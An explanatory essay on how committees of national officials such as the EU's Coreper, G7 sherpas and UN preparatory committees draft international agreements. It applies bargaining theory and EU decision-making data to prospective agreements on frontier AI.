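# Pre-negotiation committees of national officials for international AI agreements

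## What a pre-negotiation committee is and what it would do for AI

A pre-negotiation committee is a body of national officials that prepares the agenda and draft text of an international agreement before ministers or leaders decide on it. These committees rarely use that name. The European Union, for instance, has a committee of ambassadors, and the United Nations often sets up a preparatory committee when it plans a treaty conference. Members speak for their governments under instructions and leave the final decision to someone more senior.

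Pre-negotiation committees start by setting the agenda, deciding which questions governments will discuss and in what form. The Council of the EU's *Global Artificial Intelligence governance* (2024) is a small example. In this background paper, the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months, gave the EU states' ambassadors two questions to guide a discussion of how the EU should approach AI governance worldwide. The ambassadors and their deputies form the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper), which prepares the work of the Council, where national ministers meet.

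Officials also draft texts, which can go quickly when the text is short and not legally binding. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the European Commission showed three draft summit documents to a working party of national officials on 8 May, took their comments, and submitted revised versions on 13 May. The next step, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2024), was for Coreper to recommend that ministers let the Commission negotiate and sign them.

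The remaining task is to cut the disputes down to a few choices that ministers can settle. The IIEA, a Dublin policy institute, writes in *The European Union in 12 Objects 3. The Table* that the ambassadors' role is to "reduce the areas of disagreement". For example, the Council of the EU (2026) revised a negotiating mandate on changes to the EU's AI rules in April. The mandate listed five political topics for the next round of talks with the European Parliament. One was a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Another was whether the EU's AI Office or national authorities should supervise certain systems.

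Sometimes the officials fail to agree. On 5 November 2025, Coreper could not settle the EU's position for a tobacco treaty meeting that would open twelve days later. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2025) notes only that the ambassadors decided to come back to it.

### Four types of committee

Coreper is the standard example of a committee of resident ambassadors, who live in one city and deal with each other all year. Its more political half, Coreper II, consists of the 27 permanent representatives (ambassadors posted to an international organisation). They usually meet at least once a week, according to the Council of the EU's *Coreper II* page. Their deputies sit in the other half, Coreper I, which handles AI files.

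Sherpas are leaders' personal representatives who prepare summits such as the G7 or G20. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally has the job. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), sherpas prepare the summit's final declaration and its "political deliverables". Sherpas meet much less often than the ambassadors in Brussels. The G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) dates the second sherpa meeting of France's 2026 presidency to 22–24 March, ahead of a leaders' summit in mid-June.

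An ad hoc preparatory committee is set up to draft a single text. The committee for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, held six sessions over two years. It finished on 3 April 1998 by adopting a draft statute for a treaty conference in Rome that summer (UN, 1998).

A group of governmental experts usually takes on a narrower and more technical subject. Its members represent governments and many are diplomats, so the word "expert" is a little misleading. The best-known group on an AI subject deals with lethal autonomous weapons, under a 1980 UN convention that restricts particular kinds of arms. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that research on those talks has focused on how hard it is to reach agreement.

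Coreper is also a standing body that continues from one agreement to the next, while the criminal court committee closed when it finished its draft. But a committee meant to be temporary can last for decades. *The Politics and Practices of COREPER I* (Williams, 2024), by the United Kingdom's last deputy ambassador to the EU, mentions a special committee on agriculture that the member states set up as a temporary measure in 1960. It was still meeting more than sixty years later.

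Two other kinds of body resemble a pre-negotiation committee but do different work. The first is a scientific panel, which reports what researchers know. The usual model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, aims to be "never policy-prescriptive". *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, quotes this motto and treats scientific and political consensus-building as separate functions. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI. Its findings may persuade negotiators that a risk is real, but someone still has to draft what states will do about it. The second is a meeting of academics, company staff or retired officials from rival countries. Because they do not speak for a government, they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not voice, but nothing they agree commits a government. Natorski finds that states keep the decisive say over agendas and negotiation even where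 companies and civil society take part in AI diplomacy.

### How a text moves through a committee

A committee starts with a mandate, which sets what it may discuss or draft. The mandate for the criminal court's committee was to prepare a "widely acceptable consolidated text" of a convention, according to the UN's *Summary of the Proceedings of the Preparatory Committee* (1996). Delegates also have mandates from their own capitals, which set what they may accept. Williams thinks an ambassador can pursue three main objectives at most, and recalls a colleague who found the talks in the room easy but the talks with the capital really difficult.

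Somebody then writes the zero draft, the first full text put to negotiators, and the choice of drafter matters. UNEP's *MEA Negotiator's Handbook* (2007), a UN guide to environmental treaties, compares how two treaties were drafted. For the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, governments asked the secretariat for a basic text and worked from it. For the Biosafety Protocol, on trade in genetically modified organisms, the secretariat drafted only the less controversial parts, and the chair assembled the rest from countries' submissions. After several rounds, the negotiators still had a very cluttered text going into what should have been their last session. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, advises drafters to build on "agreed language", wording that states have already accepted elsewhere, and to talk to the key players before the first meeting.

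Preparing the zero draft can itself take several steps. For a 2026 review of two UN bodies on economic and social policy, the diplomats in charge worked from an elements paper and held two rounds of consultation before issuing nine pages of draft text. They planned to introduce the text on 1 May and wanted written comments by 4 May, according to the IISD's *Zero Draft Resolutions on ECOSOC HLPF Review Available* (2026).

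At the first reading, delegates give general views and then go through the paragraphs in order. The FCDO's *Peacocks Procedure 2026* (2026), a British guide for delegates to the UN Human Rights Council, describes chairs taking paragraphs three at a time. A delegate who has not received instructions from their government "reserves position", which does not commit the government to anything.

A pre-negotiation committee produces bracketed text, a draft with square brackets around wording that states have not yet agreed on. UNEP reproduces one sentence from the Biosafety Protocol talks that had more than a dozen pairs of brackets in November 1998. The sentence was about who would give notice before a modified organism crosses a border. Both "may" and "shall" were in brackets, so the negotiators had not settled whether giving notice would be a duty. Some brackets mean only that a delegation needs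 time to consult.

Chairs usually resolve bracketed text by moving the discussion to a smaller group. They send a hard point to a contact group, often just the few states with strongly opposed views, or they pick some "friends of the chair" to look for a solution. The UN's *The Process of Negotiation* distinguishes a "negotiated fix", which the opponents work out together, from a "constructed fix", which the chair or another delegate writes after consulting them. Either has to fall within what the guide calls the area of possible agreement, the wordings that no participant finds unacceptable, so better drafting will not help if no such wording exists.

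Delegates consult their capitals throughout the negotiations. The British guide tells them to send every first draft home at once and set a deadline for instructions. Near the end, lawyers review the wording article by article. UN treaties are normally authentic in six languages, so a translation error can lead to a dispute about an obligation. When the EU prepared to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the texts went to lawyer-linguists, who check that the language versions have the same legal meaning. The Council of the EU then asked Coreper for its agreement in principle.

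The committee's last step is to send its draft to the people who decide. According to a UN conference document, the Rome conference received a draft statute and final act with 116 articles, and its draft rules of procedure made that text the basic proposal for discussion. The text still had many brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, but John Washburn, who co-chaired a group campaigning for the court, considered it a victory. He told Inter Press Service that after years of debate there was "a single, unified, consolidated text". Ministers may reopen anything in such a draft. Even in the EU, the Council can call any Coreper agreement into question, according to the EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee (PRC)*.

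### Consensus and reservations

Most international bodies try to adopt texts by consensus, meaning that a text passes without a vote if no state objects. A state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass, but because any state can also block it by objecting, officials spend much of their time on the most reluctant member. Most files in Coreper I instead need only a qualified majority, usually 55% of the states with 65% of the population, so one state normally can't block a text alone.

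A reluctant state can also make a reservation when it joins a treaty, declaring that a particular provision will not apply to it or will apply only in altered form. This is unrelated to "reserving position" during a reading. If the treaty has no rule on reservations, states may make any that are compatible with its object and purpose, and other states generally have twelve months to object. According to UNEP, most environmental treaties forbid reservations so that all parties have the same obligations. A state may still make an interpretative declaration, which sets out how it understands a clause without changing the clause's legal effect.

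The committee normally drafts the rule on reservations along with the rest of the text. Allowing reservations may bring in a state that would otherwise block the text. But in an agreement on AI, a state's reservation to an inspection clause could remove most of what the other states wanted from that state.

### Why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These change with every new generation, so an agreement that named particular models would soon cover the wrong ones.

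Governments have discussed frontier AI models mainly at summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three purposes for the summits: sharing evidence, providing an occasion for national announcements, and harmonising rules. A day or two is long enough for the first two, but harmonising rules requires drafting a text. The summits take place about once a year, while the leading developers release new models several times a year. Officials who met between summits could at least keep the text up to date.

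Pre-negotiation committees would not necessarily be fast. The EU has the most developed preparatory system, and its ordinary laws take an average of 22 months from start to finish. That average includes negotiation with the European Parliament, which a treaty committee would not face, and the EU institutions once finished their talks on single-use plastics in six months. Even so, a standing committee may not keep pace with AI, which Williams names as a field where a law may be out of date before it is enacted.

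The subject is also technical, and few diplomats know it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge that the diplomats who would have to negotiate AI agreements remain largely unaware of AI's implications. In both the United States and China, the officials who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority lack the expertise, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Bringing generalist ambassadors together would not fix this. Coreper's ambassadors are also mostly career diplomats, and they manage because about 150 specialised working parties go through the texts line by line first.

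Ministers and leaders have very little time. The 2026 G7 summit was scheduled to cover trade, finance, development and several other subjects in three days. In that time, leaders can choose between two versions of a clause on reporting AI incidents, but they cannot write the clause themselves.

A serious objection to such a committee is that procedure isn't the obstacle to agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On that view, there is almost no room for agreement on the questions that matter most, and a committee would produce only bracketed text, meaning wording that governments haven't agreed on. But Wilkinson and colleagues also expect that a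 crisis may suddenly make governments willing to act, and they want "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks ready for that moment. That is a reason to have a committee anyway, since someone would have to draft the frameworks beforehand and keep them current.

Middle powers might do some of that drafting. Here the term means states other than the United States and China that have influence over AI policy, such as the United Kingdom or France. According to the UN's negotiation guide, great powers often struggle to devise compromises because their decision-making is slow and complex, while smaller delegations can explore options more freely. It is less clear whether middle powers want the role. Wilkinson and colleagues think that worry about losing access to frontier technology has made these states less keen on strict rules.

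### Three conditions

The usual explanations for why some committees succeed are trust among the members, a shared legal framework, and continuous contact. Each of these claims needs separate testing. Williams stresses trust and connects it to closed meetings that members, by convention, do not report to the press. The legal claim is that officials compromise more readily when common rules bind them all and no one has a veto. The claim about contact is that people who will meet again next week on a different file, perhaps as allies, have reason not to press their demands too far.

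The EU has all three, so we cannot tell from its record alone which of them matters. Other bodies lack one or more. The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, and the French Foreign Ministry credits shared values for its effectiveness. The criminal court committee met for only six sessions in two years but still delivered a single draft, with the text not yet agreed in brackets.

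## What bargaining theory says about preparing texts in advance

The theory of pre-negotiation started from conflicts in which the parties refused to meet. In the mid-1980s, Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who had worked on the Arab-Israeli conflict, examined what happens before governments decide to negotiate. *Negotiating in the Balkans* (Pantev, 2000) summarises the three phases he described. First, the parties define the problem. Second, each commits itself to a negotiated settlement, which it will do only if it thinks that the present situation no longer serves its interests and that a settlement it could accept is available. Third, they arrange the negotiation by agreeing on objectives, procedures and terminology, which can take a very long time.

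Most of what a pre-negotiation committee does belongs to this last phase. Officials can arrange a negotiation and draft texts for it, but they can't supply the commitment, which Wilkinson and colleagues think is missing in Washington on frontier AI.

Saunders thought that talks would fail unless the parties shared some definition of the problem. Janice Gross Stein drew a looser conclusion from five case studies in *Getting to the Table* (1989), a book on pre-negotiation. The parties in those cases defined a problem without sharing a diagnosis of it. Governments also worry about AI for different reasons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists autonomous AI systems, military uses, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the risks that states might want to reduce. If Stein is right, officials could start work without deciding which of these is the worst. They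 would still have to decide before writing a clause on when the limits end, because that clause has to define when the problem is solved.

### Why talking first lowers the risk

Opening formal talks is risky for a government. The other side may accept a concession without offering one in return, or the government may anger its supporters at home without gaining anything. William Zartman, who also wrote in the 1989 book, saw pre-negotiation as a way to learn about these risks before making firm commitments. Officials exchange information, so each government better understands what it would lose under an agreement and what it would lose if talks failed. They can discard the worst options early and find out whether the other side would reciprocate a concession. For example, a government might ask privately whether a rival would also accept a rule on reporting serious AI incidents before saying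 in public that it would accept one. If the rival would not, the government can withdraw with less damage than if it had left a formal conference.

Pruitt (2015) describes a party's "readiness" as motivation to end the conflict combined with optimism about reaching agreement, and argues that exploratory talks require less readiness than negotiation. Governments may therefore join these early talks when they wouldn't join a negotiation. Motivation grows when a party sees that it is not winning, or that the conflict is causing intolerable losses or risks. A state that believes it is ahead in AI lacks the first reason, but may still have the second.

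Stein found that pre-negotiation had lasting effects in all five cases. It framed the problem and set limits on the negotiation that followed, and in at least half the cases it also produced the agenda. Even a rough agenda reduced uncertainty, because the parties knew which subjects would not be discussed.

Most of this theory is about getting enemies to negotiate, which differs from the weekly work of ambassadors in Brussels. The closest case in the book is the Uruguay Round of trade talks, where the parties already had common rules and regular dealings. Stein concluded that pre-negotiation there was almost "business as usual". Zartman also expected existing rules and institutions to do part of the preparatory work, but warned that there were no control cases to show that they made that work easier. The lack of control cases still makes it hard to argue from theory that a standing body works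 better than an ad hoc one.

### A deal must also pass at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with the ministries, legislators and interest groups at home whose support it needs. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements that these domestic groups would accept. A deal is possible only if it lies in the win-set of every state whose agreement it needs. A US president can sign a treaty, for instance, but two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the United States can ratify it.

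Preparing a text in advance helps because officials can sound out the people who might later reject it. Zartman counted this among the main functions of pre-negotiation. He added that each side has a role in the other's domestic politics and can help build a coalition there for a settlement. Officials explore options more freely when outsiders don't know what they are discussing, but this secrecy makes it harder to consult those outsiders and can keep a legislature from shaping the text before it is finished.

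A small win-set can also help a negotiator. Putnam noted that someone who can credibly say "my parliament would never accept that" may get better terms. But if several states do this at once, there may be no text left that all of them could ratify.

### When repeated contact sustains cooperation

The case for continuous contact rests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states have an agreement, and each state either complies or cheats in each round. If both comply, each gets a reward, R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other state does.

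Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Hamilton College, explains that a payoff arriving t rounds from now is worth δ^t times its value today. A government with a yearly factor of 0.4 values a benefit next year at 40% of the same benefit now, perhaps because it expects to lose office or expects the technology to change.

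Suppose that each state complies until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The two choices are worth:

- complying forever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)
- cheating now: T + δP / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, gives the same value for these payoffs.

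A yearly factor of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. Complying is worth 3 / 0.6 = 5, while cheating is worth about 5.7. If the same two states, just as impatient as before, play every quarter instead, the factor per round becomes 0.4^(1/4), or about 0.80. Dividing the year into quarters shrinks all the payoffs in the same proportion, so the threshold is still 0.5 and cooperation lasts. But if the temptation is larger, with T = 20, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89, and cooperation fails even with quarterly rounds.

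| Temptation (T) | Rounds | Discount factor per round | Threshold | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yearly | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| 5 | Quarterly | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 20 | Quarterly | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
| 20 | Monthly | 0.93 | 0.89 | Yes |

Monthly rounds would save the agreement at T = 20 but would fail once T passed about 28. The conclusion that officials should just meet more often depends on two assumptions.

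One assumption is that each state sees any cheating by the end of the round and can respond. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls the ability to tell cooperation from defection and respond in kind "recognition and control capabilities". A round is therefore the time between a breach and the response to it, which may be very different from the time between meetings. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a condition of the same form as the threshold above, using the "detection lag" as the relevant time. If ambassadors meet every week but would need a year to discover a secret training run, each round lasts a year.

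This suggests that regular contact helps officials draft a treaty more than it helps get governments to comply with it. In a committee such as Coreper, a member might cheat by leaking a colleague's private offer or going back on a compromise, but the others usually find out within days and the gain is small. An official who deals honestly with colleagues every week may still represent a government that is breaking the treaty they wrote.

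The other assumption is that payoffs accrue round by round. This is roughly true for a tariff or a fishing quota, since a state that cheats for three months gets about three months of extra trade or fish.

### What a decisive lead does to the calculation

Some governments may expect a lead in advanced AI to settle the competition permanently. The gain from cheating is then a single prize, which doesn't shrink when the rounds get shorter. Suppose the prize is worth 20 points, while complying earns 3 a year and mutual cheating earns 1. At a yearly discount factor of 0.4, the 2-point advantage of complying, added up over all future years, is worth less than 4 points today. No schedule of meetings or inspections therefore makes complying worth more than the prize once a state is able to take it.

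The punishment may fail as well. The grim trigger works because a state that cheats earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round. But a state that has won a decisive lead might keep earning 4 whatever the others do. P would then be larger than R in the formula, which puts the threshold above 1, where no discount factor can reach it. Finke assumes that states could not shut down one another's AI infrastructure, so the main penalty for breaking an agreement would be a damaged reputation. That matters most to a state that still gains from trading with the others, and Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would still gain from this trade.

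Such an agreement needs a way to detect a breach before the violator's lead becomes decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long the other parties have to do so. In the main example, two states pause frontier AI development, one six months behind the other, and either could resume in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in. Monitoring has to improve as this window shrinks, and eventually it costs more than the states gain from cooperating. With Gan's payoffs, this happens after about 19 months, or about 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. Between two equally capable states, the agreement cannot hold even at the start if a six-month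 lead is enough to be decisive.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these months are not forecasts, but the mechanism matters for drafting. A rule that inspectors must detect a breach within a year would be adequate on the first day of Gan's pause. Twelve months into the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who found a breach after ten months would meet the deadline but could be too late to stop it from catching up. The text would have to tighten its deadlines on a schedule, or someone would have to keep revising it, which is one of the better theoretical arguments for a standing body.

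*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing drafts by asking under which type of agreement defecting first would least increase a state's chance of winning the AI race.

The temptation also depends on what governments believe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear a rival's victory more than losing control of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when they are nearly level. If they fear loss of control enough, both pause with little persuasion. Between these cases, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race but is afraid of pausing alone. Preparatory talks can help most in this middle range, because each state lacks confidence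 about the other's intentions.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence includes expert statements and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what a cabinet believes. A state's position in the race may matter too. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move 1 step. The final prize was 100, compared with 4 for each round. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe move. An agreement may therefore be most fragile when one party thinks it is losing. According to Pruitt, this is also when that party has most reason to talk.

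### Why a long future can slow the drafting

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) identify three main influences on whether states cooperate: shared interests, the number of players, and the "shadow of the future", meaning the weight that states give to later dealings. A standing committee should increase that weight. Fearon accepts that giving more weight to later dealings helps states keep an agreement, but argues that it can also make one harder to reach.

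States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one. Fearon treats this stage as a contest in which two states each hold out for their preferred version, and both lose the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. If they expect the agreement to last for decades, each state gains more from getting its preferred version and has more reason to hold out for it.

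Fearon's formula shows how much patience can delay agreement. Suppose one version gives a state 70% of the benefits and the other gives it 30%, and that for each year without agreement, each side loses half of what the whole benefit would be worth. If the states could enforce either version and don't settle at once, two governments with a yearly discount factor of 0.4 take a little over three months on average to agree, while two with a factor of 0.9 take almost two and a half years. The patient governments are the slowest to agree, although they are also the most likely to comply once they do.

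An expiry date may ease this, because Fearon finds that states bargain less hard over agreements they expect to end soon. Finke proposes a five-year AI agreement with an option to extend it by two years, though Finke's reason is that a new organisation needs the time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The short term would probably also speed up drafting, but it would weaken the incentive to comply as the expiry date approached.

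### The power of the drafter

Whoever writes the text has an advantage, even under consensus, where every state has a veto. In a simple example, the possible agreements lie on a line, where 0 is the status quo and higher numbers mean stricter rules. Three states want agreements at 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers a text closer to what it wants.

The state that wants 2 is two steps from the status quo of 0, so it accepts anything between 0 and 4. The state that wants 5 accepts anything up to 10, and the state that wants 9 accepts anything up to 18, so all three accept any text between 0 and 4. A drafter who wants 2 proposes 2, while a drafter who wants 9 proposes almost 4, and either text passes. The second text is nearly twice as strict, even though the states' preferences are the same in both cases.

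The power to draft depends on several other things:

- **The voting rule.** If any two of the three states could adopt a text, the drafter who wants 9 could propose exactly 9. The state that wants 5 would be four steps away from it, against five from the status quo, and would vote in favour.
- **Ratification.** If the parliament of the most reluctant state wants 1.5, it will accept nothing above 3. The ambitious drafter then has to stop just short of 3, and has to know about the parliament.
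- **The cost of having no agreement.** Suppose a serious AI accident makes the status quo worse, so that it now sits at −3. The state that wants 2 will accept anything up to 7. The drafter who wants 9 can get almost 7, while the one who wants 2 still proposes 2.

The last of these bears on the "off-the-shelf" treaties that Wilkinson and colleagues want ready for a crisis. After an accident, governments will accept a much wider range of texts, so it matters much more who wrote the one they are considering.

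The example exaggerates the drafter's advantage because it assumes that the others can only accept or reject the draft. Real delegates propose amendments and put brackets around wording they dislike. A text at 3.9 also leaves the most reluctant state only slightly better off. That state could block the text and lose almost nothing, so a careful drafter would offer it more. But the drafter still has an advantage in a consensus body, because the draft wording stays by default and a state that wants to change it has to persuade everyone else.

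### How preparation can fail

Economists and political scientists call the relationship between ministers and the officials who negotiate for them a principal-agent relationship. The officials (the agents) know more about the talks than the ministers (the principals) and may want slightly different things. They may care more about finishing a text or staying on good terms with the colleagues they see every week. The trust among ambassadors that Williams values may widen these differences.

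A minister's final approval is a limited check on officials, because the minister can reject a bad text but may never learn that a better one was possible. In the example above, the best available text for the minister who wants 5 is just under 4. If the official settles for 2, the minister will still approve it because it is better than the status quo. Narrow mandates and frequent reports home reduce the problem, but they also take away some of the freedom to explore that made early talks useful. On AI, few ministers could judge whether their officials had given too much away in a technical annex.

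States can also use talks to stall. Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that no agreement could be enforced. A government can hold out forever, or concede at once with no intention of complying. A state in the lead may prefer long talks, since it can point to them while it continues developing. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a year of unproductive meetings would be long by comparison. Exploratory talks are easy to join, even for governments that don't want an agreement, which makes stalling easier. People disagree about whether the UN talks on autonomous weapons are an example. It's hard to tell from outside, because a state that is stalling behaves much like one that is holding out for better terms.

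Early drafts can also harden positions. Fearon notes that leaders may find it very hard to produce new offers, because they must first build agreement among ministries and interest groups at home. Once several ministries have approved a line in a draft, changing it means asking all of them again. Delegations also learn to put demands into the text early to trade away later, which can leave pages of bracketed, unagreed text.

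Pantev recommends using pre-negotiation mainly for learning, with informal workshops before any formal bargaining. Early talks are less risky because nobody has committed to anything, which is consistent with this advice. A written draft removes part of that protection, since a government that accepts a sentence and later rejects it will have to explain why.

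## How much the EU's committee of ambassadors settles before ministers meet

Ministers formally adopt the laws that pass through the Council of the EU, but officials have often finished the text by then. Researchers' estimates of the ministers' share of the work range from about 10% to 74%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### From working party to ministers

Coreper, the EU's committee of ambassadors, has its legal basis in Article 240(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), Coreper examines every item on the ministers' agenda in advance, unless it decides otherwise, and tries to reach an agreement that ministers can simply adopt. If it can't, it should offer them options or suggested solutions where appropriate. Ministers can skip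 this step only in an emergency and if they all agree.

A draft law normally comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and goes first to a working party of national officials. The presidency chairs most working parties and both halves of Coreper, the committee of ambassadors. It should send a file to Coreper only when there is a reasonable prospect of progress at that level. Coreper can send the file back to the working party, but only with a precise problem to solve.

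Coreper II handles general and foreign affairs, economic and financial policy, and justice. Coreper I handles most other subjects, including telecommunications, which usually covers AI files. The Special Committee on Agriculture handles most farm policy.

Two groups of diplomats, the Antici Group for Coreper II and the Mertens Group for Coreper I, prepare the ambassadors' meetings. When each group meets, the presidency explains what it hopes to get from each agenda item, encourages delegations to reveal the positions they will take, and then finalises the agenda. An ambassador should therefore know before the Coreper meeting which colleagues are likely to object.

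The Council labels each item according to whether anyone still needs to discuss it:

- **"I" point:** the working party has agreed, and Coreper passes the file on without discussion.
- **"II" point:** the ambassadors discuss it.
- **"A" point:** the officials have agreed, and ministers can approve the text without debate.
- **"B" point:** ministers discuss it.

Ministers adopt the A points together at the start of a meeting, and the subjects are often outside those ministers' field. Legally there is only one Council, so agriculture ministers can adopt an asylum law if theirs is the next meeting. Any minister, or the Commission, can ask to withdraw an A point, which then comes off the agenda unless the Council decides otherwise. Coreper can take some procedural decisions itself, such as whether ministers should hold a public debate, but it cannot adopt a law.

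Many of the rules exist to save time. Speakers should normally take no more than two minutes, and the chair should avoid going round the whole table, which would take 54 minutes if all 27 states spoke for two minutes each. Delegates who dislike a text must propose other wording in writing. Those who agree should stay silent, and the chair takes silence as agreement in principle. The presidency removes a draft law from the ministers' agenda if Coreper has not finished with it at least a full week before the week of the meeting, unless the law is urgent.

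### Counting the decisions

For years the standard estimate came from a 1997 book on the Council by Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace. According to the book, working parties settled about 70% of decisions, senior committees 15–20% and ministers 10–15%. Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace warned that the figures were "hearsay evidence", reportedly from a member of Coreper, but textbooks and other researchers repeated them.

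Häge (2008), in *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?*, replaced the estimate with a count by tracing a sample of 180 binding laws that came into force in 2003 through the Council's records. If each law is credited to the last level that discussed it before formal adoption, ministers decided 35% of the laws, senior committees 22% and working parties 43%. If each is credited to the highest level that discussed it at any time, ministers decided 48%, committees 21% and working parties 31%.

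Häge also compared these results with earlier figures from van den Bos (1991), van Schendelen (1996), Andersen and Rasmussen (1998), Gomez and Peterson (2001), and the 2006 edition of Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace's book.

| Study | Sample | What counts towards the ministers' share | Ministers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace (1997) | An insider's estimate, no stated period | Not stated | 10–15% |
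| van den Bos | 74 laws important to the Netherlands, 1987 | An expert said ministers took the most important decisions | 47% |
| van Schendelen | Agriculture ministers' agendas, 1992–93 | Ministers decided the item at the meeting | 13% |
| Andersen and Rasmussen | 43 environmental laws, 1993–94 | Ministers discussed the law | 74% |
| Gomez and Peterson | Foreign ministers' agendas, 1995–2000 | The item was a B point | 52% |
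| Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace (2006) | Agendas in all fields, last quarter of 2004 | The item was a B point | 34% |
| Häge, last level | 180 laws, 2003 | Ministers were the last to discuss the law | 35% |
| Häge, highest level | The same 180 laws | Ministers discussed the law at any time | 48% |

The 34% for 2004 is Häge's recalculation, because the percentages printed in the book did not match its raw numbers.

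Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Van Schendelen's 13% excludes items that ministers discussed without deciding, and including them raises the figure to 35%.

Counting agenda items also understates the role of ministers. When they settle a law, they usually agree on the substance at one meeting, and the law returns to a later meeting as an A point after lawyers check the wording. Suppose ministers settle four out of ten laws in debate, and all ten later come back for formal adoption. The agendas will show four B points and ten A points, so the ministers' share will appear to be 29% instead of 40%. Such double counting is common. Häge found that ministers formally adopted only 4 of their 63 laws at the meeting where they settled them. Häge, like Andersen and Rasmussen, avoided the double counting by tracing each law from start to finish.

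How much the committee settles also depends on the subject. Foreign ministers discussed about half of their agenda items in Gomez and Peterson's study, but in Häge's sample ministers decided only 1 of 17 laws in general and foreign affairs. Häge left out the common foreign and security policy and many trade agreements, where foreign ministers do most of their important work.

### Coreper's own share

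Coreper looks less dominant in these figures than its reputation suggests. The 22% for senior committees includes 11 laws that the Special Committee on Agriculture decided. Coreper itself decided 29 of the 180 laws, or about 16%, while working parties decided 77.

But counting which level finished each law captures only part of each level's influence. Working parties finished 23 of the laws on economic and financial affairs, but Coreper II had already discussed 13 of them. Ministers also discussed 24 laws and then returned them to officials, who finished them. One likely reason is that the European Parliament often proposed amendments after ministers had agreed among themselves, and Coreper I had to decide whether to accept them.

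The share of laws that ministers decided varied widely between fields. They decided five of the six laws on employment and social policy, but only 12 of the 45 on agriculture and fisheries. Across eight fields, Häge found that each additional law was associated with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in the ministers' share. This may be because ministers with many files have to be selective, or because newer fields of EU law involve more basic conflicts over whether the EU should regulate at all, which officials cannot settle.

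Eight fields are too few to choose between these explanations, but both suggest that ministers would be heavily involved in agreements on frontier AI. A committee on that subject would probably produce only a few texts, and governments still disagree about whether to have binding international rules. The committee's officials might settle a smaller share than EU officials do on farm policy.

All the samples also date from 2004 or earlier. The EU has since gained members, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 made joint lawmaking with Parliament the normal procedure, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the Council today. They still show that officials finish a large share of EU laws and that the old 10–15% figure for ministers was too low for legislation.

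### What an A point can hide

Ministers may approve an A point without debate because the text is easy to agree on. A technical change to a customs form counts the same as a major reform, so a high share of laws settled by officials may partly reflect a large number of minor files.

Officials may also have anticipated what their ministers want. An ambassador who knows that the minister would reject a clause has little reason to accept it in Coreper, especially when the minister could have the A point withdrawn. The minister then adopts the text without debate, and it counts as the officials' decision even though the minister's wishes determined the result. To separate influence from anticipation, a researcher would need to find cases where officials and ministers wanted different things and see who prevailed, which agendas don't record.

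Häge acknowledges that counting whole laws also creates a bias in the other direction, exaggerating the role of ministers. A law on which officials resolved forty disputes and ministers resolved two counts as a ministerial decision. However, those two disputes may have been the ones that mattered.

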